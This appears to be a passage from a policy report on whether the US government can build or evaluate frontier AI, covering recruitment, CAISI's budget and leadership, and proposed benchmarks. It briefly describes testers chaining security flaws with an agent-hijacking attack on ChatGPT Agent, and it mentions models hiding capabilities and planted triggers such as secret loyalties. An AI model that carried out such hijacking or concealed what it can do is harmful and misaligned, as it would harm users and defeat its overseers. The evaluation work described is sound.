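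Practice of this kind would make the laboratories better at judging AI, and might eventually help them build it. Computing power may also become less of an obstacle. Argonne National Laboratory plans a machine called Solstice with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each more than twice as fast as those in Alps. At full size, it could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about three months. A run ten times larger, which the leading companies may already be attempting, would take more than two years.

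### Whether expertise is for sale

In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood argues that proponents of public AI badly underestimate how hard it is to recruit experts. He worked on government supercomputers as a contractor before moving to the AI infrastructure business. He was responding to a 2024 report from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group. The group wanted the government to build its own AI, from chips to applications, with the help of "more affordable mission-driven staff".

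Lockwood replies that such staff do not exist in AI. He thinks experts will keep leaving government until it offers them competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. More money would fix only the pay. He says that government is slow because it works by consensus, and that poor performers can keep a salary for life with no important duties. He doubts that ambitious people would want such colleagues.

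He also asks what happens to a public data centre when Congress fails to pass a budget. During one such shutdown, Lockwood's employer, a contractor, kept paying him. During the 43-day shutdown in autumn 2025, the NNSA, which oversees the contractors at the nuclear weapons sites, sent home about 1,400 of its federal employees, while most of the contractors' staff kept working. It would be dangerous for a frontier AI laboratory to keep running while its overseers were sent home.

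These criticisms apply mostly to a project that the government runs itself. Lockwood thinks the Energy Department's partnerships with contractors and computer makers have worked well for decades, and he objects to proposals that would replace them. His claim that the sites where companies train frontier models are at least as secure as classified data centres is less convincing, because the former special forces operators who toured a data centre with Harris and Harris found that a cheap attack could disable it.

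Supporters of public AI can answer that mission, data and secure sites attract people whom money does not. There is some evidence that mission does so at Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government and has roughly 100 employees, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Davies, a computer scientist who leads a team there that attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, joined from Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. The American testing centre also recruited Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models.

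Both of them test models, though, and testers have a good reason to prefer the government, since they cannot be independent of an AI company that employs them. People who want to build the most capable model have no similar reason, because the companies have the most chips. Mission is also one of Lockwood's three conditions, so he and his opponents disagree mainly about how much it can make up for lower pay.

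The laboratories' data attracts scientists, but it does not necessarily keep AI researchers in government. Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York, started the collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank. Researchers at a company, Google DeepMind, used this public data to build AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its developers a Nobel Prize.

Secure sites may attract people who want to work on problems that only a government can show them, such as warhead design or foreign cyberattacks, but they put off researchers who want to publish, work from home or bring a phone to their desks. Lockwood's argument seems stronger when the project is building a general-purpose model, but his opponents have a good case when it is evaluating one, which requires far fewer recruits.

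### The government's own testers

In the United States, evaluating frontier models is mainly the job of CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most people still know it by the older name.

CAISI's best-known success came in July 2025, when it tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two security flaws that OpenAI had not known about. They first thought attackers could not exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a trick that hijacks an AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate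 the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Government testers caught a fault that the supplier, OpenAI, had missed, but OpenAI had given them early access and wanted them to succeed. A security flaw is also easier to judge than a safety case, since an attack either works or fails. Nobody has a similarly clear way to confirm that a model is hiding what it can do.

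CAISI has done less well since. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models describe several weaknesses that the British institute found but none that CAISI found. The British institute has more than three times as many staff, which implies that CAISI has about 30.

The British institute also has almost six times as much funding as CAISI by Transformer's count. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts it at about eight times as much. The figures differ because ABC News compares the British budget with CAISI's regular $10 million a year, while Transformer also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan.

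In a separate analysis, IFP estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI plan, or $26 million for a minimal version. It put the cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 including overheads, so the centre's $15 million would cover 43 people and nothing else. If its staff used as much AI as OpenAI's researchers do, the same money would pay for 25 people's AI use but not their salaries.

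The administration has asked for $27 million for 2027. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). A House bill would authorise $20 million, the most its sponsors could include under House rules.

More money would let CAISI hire people but would not protect them from their superiors. In February 2025 the administration reportedly planned to fire up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, and Fortune (2025) wrote that this would effectively end the centre. The centre survived, but such reports make it harder to recruit people from secure jobs. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three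 months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the head of NIST was still doing the director's job in addition to his own.

CAISI has also lost some of its freedom to publish. In June, Budd (2026) asked the White House in *CAISI Letter* about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its test results. The ban has not covered everything, as NIST has since listed an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with a task, which is open for comment until February 2027. But the centre names only Chinese models in its 2026 assessments, so Americans learn little from it about the models most of them use.

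Even good tests can fail to influence a decision. When the administration restricted access to Mythos and Fable in 2026, CAISI had apparently tested the technology only days before, and Fall had reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. Transformer reports that presidential advisers and business leaders made the decision among themselves, and that CAISI's findings seem to have made little difference. Like CAISI, the British institute has no power to regulate, but its staff work closely with other agencies, and its technology chief also advises the prime minister.

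The government could rely less on one small office. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the secret standard for dangerous hacking ability and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that existing federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the models independently. These centers already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on AI companies for money.

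This would be faster than creating a new laboratory and would avoid some federal pay limits. The agencies would still make the final decision, so they would need at least a few people who could judge the quality of an assessment. CAISI is open to guest researchers as well as permanent recruits, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Guest researchers can keep an office's knowledge current, but those who plan to return to an AI company should not judge that company's models.

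### Results that would settle the dispute

Lockwood has suggested testing whether the government can build AI models by having a government laboratory train a trillion-parameter model on one of the world's ten fastest supercomputers. The laboratory would have to train it to convergence, the point at which more training brings little improvement. The test made sense when he proposed it, but Kimi K2, a model of that size, has since been trained with less computation than Apertus, so a laboratory could now pass with a mediocre model.

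A performance standard would be better. A state-backed team would have to train a model from scratch and come within six months of the best public model on tests the team had not seen in advance. It would have to do so again a year later with most of the same people. The repetition matters because Falcon did well once and then fell behind.

The result could also help show whether state laboratories fall behind for lack of money or because of their structure. If Argonne got all of Solstice's chips, could pay market salaries and still fell two years behind, the most likely cause would be its management or its rules. If it caught up soon after the chips arrived, earlier laboratories had mainly lacked computing power.

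Testing whether the government can judge a model would be much cheaper. An independent group could hide 100 faults in a model, such as a secret loyalty or an ability that appears only after a certain phrase. The supplier's testers and the government's would search for them separately. Suppose the supplier found 60 and the government found 40. If the supplier had also found all 40, the government's team would be useful only for checking that the supplier reported honestly. If 20 of the 40 were new, the two teams together would catch 80, and the government would have shown that it can find faults a supplier misses. CAISI's current staff could take this test before Congress decides whether to give CAISI $84 million a year.
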